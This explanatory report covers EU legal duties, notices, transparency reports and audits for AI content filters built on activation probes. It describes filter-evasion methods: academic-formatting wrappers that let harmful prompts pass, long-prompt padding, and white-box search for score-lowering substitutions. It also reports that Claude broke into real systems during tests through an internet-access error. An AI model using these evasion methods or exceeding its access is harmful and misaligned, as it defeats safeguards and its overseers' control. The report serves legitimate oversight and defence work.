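Showing that a model uses some information requires an experiment like the one on political censorship in which Frank altered a model's activations and observed how its answers changed. The developer of a content filter doesn't need such an experiment, since a probe can flag messages correctly whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. But without one, a notice should say that a filter classified the message as dangerous, not that the model recognised it as dangerous.

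### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement has to cover

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
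- whether automated means detected the content or took the decision;
- the law or contract term that the content broke, with an explanation of why;
- how the user can contest the decision.

The reason given to the user also has to be specific enough for them to contest the decision effectively. Almost none of the required information depends on what happens inside a classifier. An operator with a probe knows what it restricted, for how long and by what means. Explaining why the content broke a rule is harder, and requires a person or a text classifier as well as the probe.

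The first court ruling on this duty seems to have come from Amsterdam. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, posted a link on X, formerly Twitter, to a news report about criticism of EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse images. The Dutch word for child pornography triggered an automated filter. X then hid Mekić's account from searches and suggestions and stopped showing his posts to people who did not follow him. X did not tell him about the restriction, which he learned of from other users, or about lifting it five days after the post.

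On 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken Article 17. X pointed to three messages it had sent. One was an automatic reply with no information about the restriction. The court found another "far too generally" worded, and X could not show that Mekić had received it. The third, a January 2024 letter from X's lawyers, was the first to identify the post, but it left out the extent of the restriction and the ways to contest it. X also argued that sending such notices was disproportionate given the number of posts it handles. The court answered that the law places greater demands on large platforms.

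Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, adds that Article 17 has a few narrow exceptions, such as one for misleading commercial content, but no general test of proportionality. He also notes that Mekić could prove the restriction fairly easily, because anyone could search for the account and fail to find it. A user whose posts appear lower in other people's feeds would have much more trouble proving it, as would a chatbot user who receives a deliberately weakened answer.

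X's filter looked for certain words and did not use a probe, so X could have explained the flag in one sentence. Its failure to do so was not due to the difficulty of interpreting a classifier.

### Data protection law

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people in the EU obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For those decisions, Article 15 also requires the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

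The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted both articles in cases about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to an operator that has an employee approve every ban a filter recommends, though the court has not ruled on such a case.

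In February 2025, the court explained what "meaningful information" is. A mobile phone company had refused somebody a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. Publishing a probe's weights would therefore not satisfy the law, and reporting that the filter passes the message when a certain file is removed would come much closer.

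Mekić had also brought a GDPR case, which the Amsterdam District Court decided on 4 July 2024. X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had set the filter's parameters. The court disagreed, because nobody had been involved in the decision to restrict this account. Human involvement would count only if the person considered all the relevant data and had the authority to change the outcome. The court also found the restriction's effect significant, since Mekić used the account professionally and a suspected link to child abuse could have had serious consequences for him.

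X should therefore have told him about the restriction when it imposed it. The court ordered X to explain which factors the filter had used, in enough detail for him to understand and challenge the reasons. X also had to disclose internal labels, reputation scores and the log of actions on his account. He had not asked for the algorithm, and the court said he had no right to it. X would have to pay €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. A court in Ghent reached a similar conclusion about Meta. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, Meta had not explained the logic of an automated restriction. Leerssen reports that the user in that case, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, received €27,279 in damages.

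X released the log with large parts blacked out and appealed, citing trade secrets. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that Mekić had received only about 10% of his data by the time the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full log and rejected most of X's redactions because X had described only general risks. For example, X could not explain why showing Mekić the labels on his own account would help anyone evade its systems. The court let X withhold the names of employees and the exact times of automated actions. The times could have shown bot operators how quickly X's systems react, and the judges thought the date was enough for Mekić.

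### Blocked prompts and banned accounts

These rulings concern accounts on a social network. A chatbot operator's obligations to a user are less clear, and they depend on whether the operator has blocked a prompt or banned the account.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act probably covers a ban. It explicitly includes suspending or closing an account, but it applies only to hosting services. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as services that store information provided by users at their request. A chatbot that saves conversations for users to return to seems to fit, though no court appears to have ruled on the question.

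Article 17 probably does not cover a single blocked prompt. The operator has declined to produce something new, but the prompt usually stays visible in the conversation, so the operator has not restricted the visibility of anything the user provided. Article 17 also covers suspending part of a service, and a lawyer could argue that a refusal does this, but the argument seems weak for one unanswered question. It would be stronger if the operator locked the whole conversation, and stronger still if it deleted an uploaded file.

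A ban could well count as a significant effect under the GDPR if the user relies on the chatbot for work, and a report to the police almost certainly would. A single blocked prompt rarely would, so the user would usually have no right to an explanation of the filter's logic. But users have a right to a copy of their personal data regardless of the size of the effect. This includes any flag and score the operator stores with their account. The operator needs a specific reason, such as protecting a trade secret, to withhold any of this data.

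### A model notice

An operator could send a useful notice for a blocked prompt even where no law requires one. In the following example, which is for a filter with a fallback, Model A is the newer model and Model B is the older one.

> Model B, a less capable model, answered your message of 5 December instead of Model A. Your account and your other conversations work as before. An automated filter placed the message in the category "growing or modifying dangerous pathogens" (section 4.2 of our usage policy), mainly because of the attached file "methods_draft". When we ran the filter again without that file, it did not flag the message. We block some harmless requests in this category on purpose, because dangerous requests can look the same. No person has read the message. We will keep a record of the flag for 30 days, and you can ask us for a copy. You can use Model B's answer, send the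 message again without the file, or ask a person to review the decision. You can also complain to your data protection authority or go to court. We have left out the filter's score, its threshold and the exact words that triggered it, because they would help people evade the filter.

| Part of the notice | Purpose | Where the operator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the message | Tells the user how far to trust the answer and what else the flag affects | Its own logs |
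| Category and rule | Gives the user something to argue against | The probe that flagged the message, and the policy behind its labels |
| The file that caused the flag | Lets the user correct the problem or spot a mistake | A second run without the file |
| Deliberate blocking of harmless requests | Avoids an accusation that the operator can't support | The policy on safety margins |
| Automation and records | Shows that nobody has judged the message yet, and what the user can request | Its own logs |
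| Ways to respond | Makes the rest of the notice usable | The appeals procedure |

The notice never states that the user wanted to do something dangerous, or that Model A thought so, because a probe's score isn't evidence of either. For a ban, the notice would also have to explain why the user's messages broke the rule, and a person should write or check that explanation.

Leaving out the score and the threshold keeps attackers from measuring their progress, but the names of features can be even more useful to them. After Bricken and colleagues found that academic formatting lowered the score, they wrote three short requests for such formatting and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the 900 combinations passed as harmless, even with the classifier trained on ordinary activations. Polite phrases they chose by looking at the largest raw weights had far less effect. Readers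 of a notice that truthfully explained how formatting affected the score would have learned how to defeat the filter.

Naming the file also reveals information, but usually less, because removing the file from a harmful request often removes the dangerous part too. An operator could limit how many of these tests each account gets. For weapons, it could name only the category and give the rest of the explanation to the person who reviews the decision.

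Such exceptions should be narrow. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion by Irion, Leerssen and Metikos for the X appeal, argues that giving users access to their own moderation data creates only a limited risk of evasion. The judges accepted X's objections only where X could describe a concrete danger. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that an organisation claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The operator therefore has to keep the score, threshold, passage and probe version that it withholds from the user. The version is needed to reproduce the decision after the probe is retrained.

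## Telling the public how the filter works

A notice explains one decision to one user. It can't show how often the filter is wrong, or whose harmless requests it blocks most, because that takes figures on many decisions, which only the operator has. European law already requires many online services to publish such figures, but legislators wrote the rules with users' posts in mind.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the Digital Services Act

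Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires a service's terms and conditions to describe any restrictions on what users may provide and the tools the service uses for content moderation, including algorithmic decisions and human review. The language has to be plain, so naming an "activation probe" without explaining it would hardly be enough.

Article 15 requires services to publish a report at least once a year, but exempts small companies. *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the text, lists what the report must contain. The service has to count the restrictions it imposed on its own initiative and sort them by the rule broken, the detection method and the type of restriction. It also has to describe the purposes and safeguards of its automated tools and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for them.

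The Act does not specify those indicators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template in which services report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of system, such as each classifier. The template also has text fields for how the service calculated these figures and what parameters it set. "Where possible", the service should also describe how error rates differ between groups, such as demographic categories. Very large services must break the figures down by official EU language. The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

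The public would learn a lot about a probe from a fully completed template, since the probe would have its own row and its threshold is a parameter. But the template specifies precision and recall "for automatically removed content", and recall depends on the harmful content that the service did not remove, so services have to decide for themselves what to enter for recall.

Some services also read the duty narrowly. The Irish mobile phone brand 48 uses software to flag posts on its customer forum for moderators. It argues that error rates do not apply to this software because people make the final decision. But Article 15 covers "any use" of automated means for moderation, which seems to include flagging. An operator whose staff review a probe's flags could use the same argument to avoid publishing any error rate, even though the staff might never see what the probe missed.

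The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard that digital rights groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, ask for more in some respects. A company that follows them publishes when and how it uses automation, the main criteria behind automated decisions, and the extent of human oversight. It also publishes accuracy rates and how they vary over time and across languages and types of content. Changes over time matter especially for probes, because an operator has to train a new one for every new model.

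### Posts, prompts and answers

The Act defines content moderation as activity aimed at detecting and addressing content provided by users that is illegal or breaks a service's terms. A post on a social network is clearly provided by a user. In a chatbot conversation, the user provides the prompts but not the model's replies.

A filter that checks prompts against the operator's terms seems to fit this definition, so an operator might have to include blocked prompts in its public report, even though it probably doesn't have to give the user a statement of reasons for blocking them. The operator could argue that the Act covers only intermediaries, which carry or store other people's information, and that a prompt is an instruction to a tool. No court appears to have settled the question.

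The operator's own model wrote the answer, so withholding it looks like a decision about the operator's own product. That changes if the user publishes the answer through a shared link, because the user is then providing it to others. OpenAI's report for 2024 is roughly consistent with this distinction. The moderation measures it lists include closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations, blocking search results and removing customised chatbots from a public catalogue, but not refusing to answer a prompt.

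Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August, but calls it a "hybrid service" because a chat does not necessarily involve a search. They consider it an open question whether the chat function will ever be designated separately.

Even an operator that wanted to report every blocked prompt would have trouble with the template. Its types of restriction include removal, demotion, age limits and account suspension, but not an answer from a less capable model. Its subcategories of violation include nudity, phishing and copyright infringement, but none is specifically for help with chemical weapons or hacking, so those would have to go under "other" or a broad heading such as public security. OpenAI made a similar compromise. Its *2025 EU Digital Services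 Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counted warnings to users as suspensions of the service, so the figures alone make it look as if OpenAI cut off more people than it did.

Users who want to report a harmful answer face a similar uncertainty. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They then tested OpenAI's web form for reports under the Act. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have considered private answers outside the Act, or it may have failed to process the reports.

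### Anthropic's report and its research papers

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and consists of a two-page overview and completed templates. In the overview, Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai, its chatbot service, fall within the Act, but does not list them. It also says that the template's format is "not always suitable" for such a service. It describes the training that makes Claude decline harmful requests, but notes that this protection also applies to parts of the service outside the Act.

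According to the overview, Anthropic detects violations of its usage policy in real time with "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models called 'classifiers'". This description fits text classifiers but not probes, which are not Claude models. The table compares the overview with what Anthropic's research papers and system cards disclose.

| Subject | Overview under the Act | Research papers and system cards |
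|---|---|---|
| Type of filter | Claude models used as classifiers, and hash matching for child abuse images | A probe followed by a text classifier, for weapons and later for cyberattacks |
| What it targets | Violations of the usage policy | Named weapons risks, and four groups of cybersecurity requests with examples |
| Errors | Left to the templates | A live flag rate of 0.05%, and the number of serious vulnerabilities that testers found |
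| Response to a flag | Action against accounts and blocking of web addresses | Refusals, fallbacks and deliberate blocking of harmless requests |

The difference is not evidence that Anthropic hid its probes from regulators. The probe for weapons requests was in a shadow deployment until 1 January 2026, the day after the reporting period ended, and Anthropic announced its cybersecurity probes in February. Judging by its published accounts, no probe was blocking Claude.ai users in 2025. Anthropic may also consider these filters outside the Act, or may have kept the overview short. Its report on 2026, due by the end of February 2027, will be a better test because by then it will have used probes for most of a year.

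The papers and system cards give far more technical detail than a regular report would, but they can't replace one, because Anthropic decides what to measure and when to publish. The 0.05% figure describes one system during one month, and Anthropic doesn't have to repeat the measurement in later papers. A yearly report with fixed fields would show whether the rate had risen.

Anthropic also publishes enforcement figures on its Transparency Hub, including 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. This total is a poor measure of how much the content filters block, because it includes bans for violating the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, and the page does not list how many bans began with a classifier's flag.

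### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's report for 2024 names its tools more specifically than Anthropic's overview does. OpenAI checks shared conversations and customised chatbots with a specially trained version of its Moderation API, a text classifier that other developers can also use. It uses other classifiers to look for child abuse images and for chatbots that impersonate known brands.

The report gives a relative improvement under the heading of accuracy and possible error rates. A new version of the moderation model did 42% better on "area under precision recall curve", which summarises a classifier's precision and recall over all possible thresholds. Readers cannot work out how good the new model is without the starting value, because a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 and a rise from 0.65 to 0.92 are both improvements of 42%. Even the final value would not be an error rate, because it covers all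 thresholds and a live filter uses one.

Google's nearest equivalent is a twice-yearly report on its very large platforms and search engines, such as YouTube. When Google published its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), the Commission had not designated the Gemini chatbot as one of these services. The most detailed public account of Gemini's cyberattack probes is still a research paper by Kramár and colleagues, who measured the probes' error rates on prepared test sets.

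### Comparing reports with the EU database

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, with personal data removed, to a public EU database. The database and the yearly reports now use the same categories, so outsiders can check one against the other.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight large platforms' first reports in the new format with 630 million statements of reasons from the second half of 2025. The table shows how many actions some of the platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, as recorded in each source. The two numbers for each platform should be the same.

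| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

For Facebook and Pinterest, the number of actions in the platform's own report is within 10% of the number in the database, while YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many actions as the database. The reports and the database also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statement of reasons as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible given that X usually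 acted on the same day the content appeared.

Separate teams or systems within each company may produce the database entries and the report, and may interpret the rules differently. X, for instance, scored lowest of the eight companies for its database entries and joint highest for its report. Comparing the two records exposes errors but doesn't show which record is wrong, and it can't detect an error that both share.

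On 1 April 2026, Snap released a corrected version of its February report and kept the original available alongside it (*European Union DSA Transparency Report*, 2026). The Commission's regulation allows such corrections if the company marks each version.

A chatbot's filter would be harder to check this way. If the operator doesn't have to give a statement of reasons when it blocks a prompt, the block won't appear in the database, and the operator's own report will be the only public record.

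### TikTok's 97.6%

According to Social Media Today's coverage of TikTok's report for the second half of 2025, automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review. The filter's precision, the share of these decisions "confirmed as correct", was 97.6%.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in those six months. If the two percentages apply to all of them, automated systems made about 105 million of the removals, and about 2.5 million were wrong. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that the total included comments for the first time, so it is not comparable with earlier totals.

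Overall precision can also be high when the filter does badly in one category. Suppose 100 million of the removals were spam and similar content, with a precision of 98.5%, and 5 million were political posts, with a precision of 80%. The filter would have made 1.5 million mistakes in the first group and 1 million in the second. Overall precision would still be 97.6%, although one in five removals of political posts was wrong. These categories are invented, but only a breakdown by the real categories could rule out a similar problem.

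It is unclear who confirmed the decisions. TikTok (2023) considered the outcomes of user appeals the relevant measure of its automated moderation. If the company still uses that method, it counts every mistake that nobody appeals as a correct decision. For example, if 96 of 1,000 removals were wrong and users successfully appealed a quarter of those, the method would give a precision of 97.6%, while the true precision would be 90.4%. Having independent reviewers check a sample of removals would avoid this problem.

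Precision also doesn't measure how much harmful content the filter missed. TikTok's template gives a recall of 93.8%, which is also the share of violating content that automated systems handled. The figure therefore appears to leave out violations that neither software nor staff found. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. A recall of 0.15% would mean that its automated systems miss nearly everything, so YouTube probably calculated it differently from TikTok.

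The template also gives an accuracy of 91.8% for TikTok. If this figure, the recall of 93.8% and the precision of 97.6% all describe the same collection, almost everything in it must be a violation. In a collection with 1,000 violations, the filter would catch 938, miss 62, and also flag about 23 harmless items. Those 85 errors would be 8.2% of the collection only if it contained about 1,037 items, of which 37 were harmless. Harmless posts surely make up far more of TikTok's traffic than that. Either the three figures have different bases, or TikTok measured them on a collection consisting almost entirely of violations, which would make them a poor guide to how often the filter flags harmless posts.

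The headline measure has also changed. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The figure fell to 91.8% in the new template, probably more because the definition changed than because the filter got worse.

A filter's reported error rate depends heavily on the denominator, as Meta's figures show. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an estimate that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in one quarter. Under the Digital Services Act, Meta reported a precision of 96% for Facebook's automated moderation in the EU, so 4% of those removals were wrong. The two error rates don't conflict, because the first divides mistakes by everything people posted and the second divides them by what the filter removed. Similarly, in the earlier example of a filter for a rare harm, a probe's operator could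 truthfully report either that the filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of exchanges or that 98% of its blocks were mistakes.

### Objections to disclosure

Operators have good reason to worry that disclosure will help people evade their filters. Kramár and colleagues found that one simple probe missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. If an operator disclosed such a weakness in a filter it was using, attackers would start padding their requests.

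False positive rates are much safer to publish. A chemist benefits from knowing that the filter flags 10% of harmless chemistry questions, while an attacker learns mainly that chemistry is a bad disguise for a harmful request. Rates for very narrow categories could still help an attacker, since a category with almost no false positives might make a good disguise. An operator can reduce this risk by publishing false positive rates for broad categories and one overall figure for missed attacks, and sharing the details of those attacks only with an auditor.

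Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published the designs of their cascades, and Anthropic also published the weights it uses to combine its two scores. Both companies evidently considered these disclosures safe, but they chose what to leave out, so their example does not show that a compulsory report would be as safe.

The objection about trade secrets is weaker for error rates than for the filter itself. Article 15 requires descriptions and indicators. Even if a probe's weights were published, competitors could not use them, because they work with only one model. The training data and the detailed labelling policy are more valuable, but a public report does not have to include them. A poor error rate may embarrass an operator or drive away customers, but helping customers choose is one purpose of publishing it.

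A fairer complaint is that honest operators can look worse than their competitors. An operator that counts deliberate blocks of harmless requests as errors will report a higher error rate than one that leaves them out. It would help if all operators defined errors the same way, though the Commission's template shows that using the same column headings is not enough.

In the United States, a company can also argue that compulsory reports violate its freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, X challenged a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they forced companies to express views on contested subjects. The court suggested that the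 state could have asked companies whether they moderated a category, without also requiring them to define it. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

The ruling leaves room for some reporting duties. American courts apply a more lenient test when the government requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The number of requests a weapons filter blocked seems to fit that description. An error rate is less clear, because somebody has to judge which blocks were mistakes. A duty to report on "political misinformation" would closely resemble the law that X defeated. The First Amendment does not limit what the EU can require of companies that offer services there.

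### SB 53 and the EU code of practice

Newer AI laws apply to chatbots more directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. They can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

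The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Developers of the most capable models agree to describe their safety measures to the EU's AI Office, and the code gives filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example. They also agree to publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but they can leave out sensitive details, so the public learns less than the regulator does.

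Both documents focus mainly on whether safeguards stop disasters. An operator could satisfy them by describing how well its biology filter withstands attacks, without reporting how many students it blocks. The Digital Services Act requires error rates, but it may not cover the chat. As a result, operators seem least clearly obliged to report wrongly blocked prompts, the most common mistake of a filter for rare harms.

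### A disclosure sheet for a probe

An operator could voluntarily close much of this gap by publishing one page about each filter. The sheet below is from an imaginary operator, and all its numbers are invented. Model B is the less capable model that answers flagged requests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and period | Model A, version 3.2, from 1 January to 30 June 2026; 400 million exchanges |
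| Filter | Probe version 7 scores every exchange. A text classifier checks the 5% with the highest scores, and the two scores together decide. |
| Category | Growing or modifying dangerous pathogens (usage policy, section 4.2) |
| Safety margin | We also block detailed virology protocols, although most requests for them are harmless. |
| Threshold policy | We set the threshold so that the filter flags at most 0.05% of a fixed set of ordinary conversations. We repeat this after every retraining. |
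| Changes | We introduced probe version 7 on 1 April. The live flag rate rose from 0.04% to 0.06%. |
| Flags | 200,000 exchanges (0.05%) |
| Review of 2,000 random flags | 120 dangerous; 1,280 harmless but within the safety margin; 600 harmless and outside it |
| Missed attacks | 70 of 1,000 test attacks by outside experts |
| Harmless test requests flagged | Everyday health questions: 30 of 10,000 in English, 90 of 10,000 in Swahili. Professional virology: 820 of 2,000. |
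| Actions | Model B answered 198,000 exchanges and we refused 2,000. We suspended 40 accounts, each after human review, and reported one to the police. |
| Retention | We keep flags and scores for 30 days and the reviewed sample for one year, without account details. We do not store activations. |

A complete sheet would also give the numbers of appeals and reversals. The General Data Protection Regulation already requires operators to tell users how long they keep personal data, so filling in the last row should take little extra work.

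The review of flags separates mistakes from deliberate blocks. The operator could report that 30% of its flags were wrong if it counted only the 600 requests outside the margin as errors, or 94% if it counted every harmless request. Publishing both figures prevents the operator from making the filter look better by changing its definition of an error. A change like the one in Anthropic's definition of a false positive between June and September 2026 could otherwise have that effect.

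The row on changes gives the flag rate before and after retraining, the kind of figure Anthropic left out when it retrained its cybersecurity filter in late June. Publishing these rates does not reveal how to get past the filter.

The comparison between languages uses translations of the same harmless questions, and the test sets have to be large. With 1,000 questions per language, the same rates would produce three flags in English and nine in Swahili, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

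Missed attacks are the hardest entry to measure. The operator could look for them in a random sample of the exchanges that the filter passed, but dangerous requests are too rare for this to work well. If reviewers read 10,000 of these exchanges and found nothing dangerous, the true share of dangerous requests could still be as high as 0.03%, because even at that rate they would have about a 5% chance of finding none. In 400 million exchanges, 0.03% is 120,000 missed requests. The filter caught only about 12,000, assuming the review of flags is representative. The sheet therefore reports the result on test attacks and labels it as a test result. The filter missed 7% of the test attacks, but this is not an estimate of its miss rate in use, because real attackers may be more or less skilled than the experts.

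## Auditing a probe-based filter

An operator fills in its own disclosure sheet, so readers have to trust its figures unless somebody outside the company checks them. An auditor has to find out whether the filter follows the operator's policy, how often it is wrong, whose requests it gets wrong most, and whether the operator uses the probe or its scores for anything besides filtering.

An audit can start by checking that the filter is running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month "classifier gap" that it had not noticed earlier, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which mentions the gap in connection with chemical and biological weapons. Tests on a laboratory copy won't reveal that the live filter has stopped covering some of the traffic, because the copy still works. A simple precaution is to send a request that should always be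 flagged to the live system every day, by each route that customers use, and to investigate whenever no flag appears.

### Comparing the filter with its policy

An auditor can compare a filter with its policy by giving the policy and 1,000 test requests to specialists who have not seen the filter's decisions. Suppose the specialists disagree with the filter about 80 requests, and the operator's labelling procedure, when the auditor runs it on those 80, makes the same mistake as the filter on 60. The operator has to correct the labels for those 60. The labels for the other 20 are right, but the probe has failed to learn them. An auditor who sees only the filter's decisions can count the 80 disagreements but can't tell the operator whether to fix the labels or the probe.

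Specialists also disagree. If two of them separately review the same requests and disagree on 50, the policy is probably unclear on those, and it would be unfair to count them all as filter errors.

When an operator deliberately blocks harmless requests, as with Fable 5's block on "What is protein?", an audit against the operator's policy counts those blocks as correct. The auditor should therefore report them separately, as on the disclosure sheet.

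Other uses of a probe, such as secretly profiling users, are harder to find because they leave the model's answers unchanged, so the auditor needs a list of every probe that runs on the model and every program that reads the scores. The auditor also has to check that list against the source code.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to an AI system. The table applies the main ones to a probe-based filter.

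| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Requests and the system's answers | Error rates on the auditor's own requests, if blocks are visible |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as scores | Which requests nearly triggered the filter, and how a different threshold would change the errors |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain | Which changes to a request lower the score most |
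| Outside-the-box | Policy, code, training data, logs and internal test results | Error rates on real traffic, faulty labels and other uses of the scores |

Casper and colleagues wrote that most outside audits of commercial models had used black-box access. They objected that this access prevents auditors from studying an input or output filter separately from the model. A refusal might come from the filter or from the model's own training. Anthropic's API partly solves this by naming the classifier behind a block, but an auditor still can't tell whether the probe or the text classifier in a cascade was mainly responsible. Casper and colleagues added that a developer who knows the test questions can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

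An auditor who can see a probe's scores can find differences that don't appear in the filter's decisions. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and a harmless question scores 0.2 in standard English and 0.85 in a dialect. The filter passes both, so a black-box auditor, who sees only the decisions, finds no difference, even though the dialect version is close to being blocked. With scores, a few hundred such pairs could show that the dialect raises them. Without scores, the auditor might need tens of thousands of pairs, because flags are rare. An auditor with scores would still have to measure how often the higher scores cross the threshold.

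An auditor can use a linear probe's weights to find exactly which change in an activation lowers the score most. Finding words that produce this change is harder, but the auditor can calculate how each possible substitution would affect the score and try the most promising ones first. White-box searches like this find ways around a filter more efficiently than guessing. Real attackers, who don't have the weights, may be unable to find some of these, so a white-box attack is a stricter test than most closed systems will face, and withstanding it is stronger evidence that the filter is safe.

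Google took the opposite view of access in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was right that code is a poor guide to wrongful blocking, since inspecting a probe's weights can't show how often it stops chemists from working. An auditor's own test questions can't show this either, unless they resemble what chemists ask. The logs, which belong to the outside-the-box level, are the most useful records for this purpose.

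Operators worry that auditors will leak what they see. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections. For example, auditors could run any analysis on the operator's machines without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room under a confidentiality contract. The same arrangements would help protect users, whose conversations are in the logs.

### How many exchanges to check

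The number of items an auditor has to sample depends on the rate to be measured, *p*, and on the acceptable margin of error, *d*:

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Measuring a flag rate near 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points takes

n = 1.96² × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 0.0001² ≈ 192,000

items, of which the filter would flag about 96. A black-box auditor would have to collect 192,000 harmless requests to measure a false positive rate this precisely, and the result would be valid only for requests like those.

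With the operator's logs, an auditor can estimate the false positive rate more precisely and with much less reading. The logs contain the exact number of flags, so the auditor only has to estimate the share that are wrong. In the earlier example, the filter for a rare harm flagged about 5,000 of 10 million exchanges. Suppose the auditor reads 400 of these flags, chosen at random, and judges 392 of them harmless. Then an estimated 98% of all the flags are wrong, with a margin of 1.4 percentage points. That is 4,900 harmless exchanges, give or take about 70. The false positive rate is therefore 0.049% with a margin of less than 0.001 percentage points, which is less than a tenth of the margin from sending 192,000 test requests.

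The calculation works only if the logs are complete. An auditor can test this by sending requests from ordinary accounts and checking that they appear in the logs with the right decision.

Comparing groups requires reading more flags. If the 400 flags are spread evenly over 20 languages, each language has only 20, and its margin of error can be as large as 22 percentage points. An auditor who wants to report on a language or a profession has to draw a separate sample for it.

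### Searching for missed harm

Even samples much larger than the 10,000 exchanges in the disclosure sheet example are nearly useless for finding rare harm that a filter missed. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. About one in 2 million of the exchanges it passes is then harmful, so a random sample of 192,000 passed exchanges has about a 9% chance of containing a miss. If the filter caught nothing, the same sample would contain about two harmful exchanges on average, but it would still have a 15% chance of containing none. An auditor who reads all 192,000 and finds no harmful exchanges therefore cannot rule out that the filter catches nothing. To have a 95% chance of finding a miss by the working filter, the auditor would have to read about 6 million passed exchanges.

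Software can search far more text than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests because a setup error had connected it to the internet. The records came mostly from tests and training, not customers, but the incidents were likewise extremely rare. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for a closer review, which found four incidents. A random sample of 192,000 transcripts would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of the four.

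Anthropic already knew of those incidents from narrower searches. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic found this set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the fourth incident was in it. A larger sample from the original 141,000 would not have included that incident. Auditors therefore have to ask which records an operator's search leaves out.

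The same two-stage method could find harmful requests that a content filter missed, unless the first scan also misses them. A well-disguised request may get past both the filter and the first scan.

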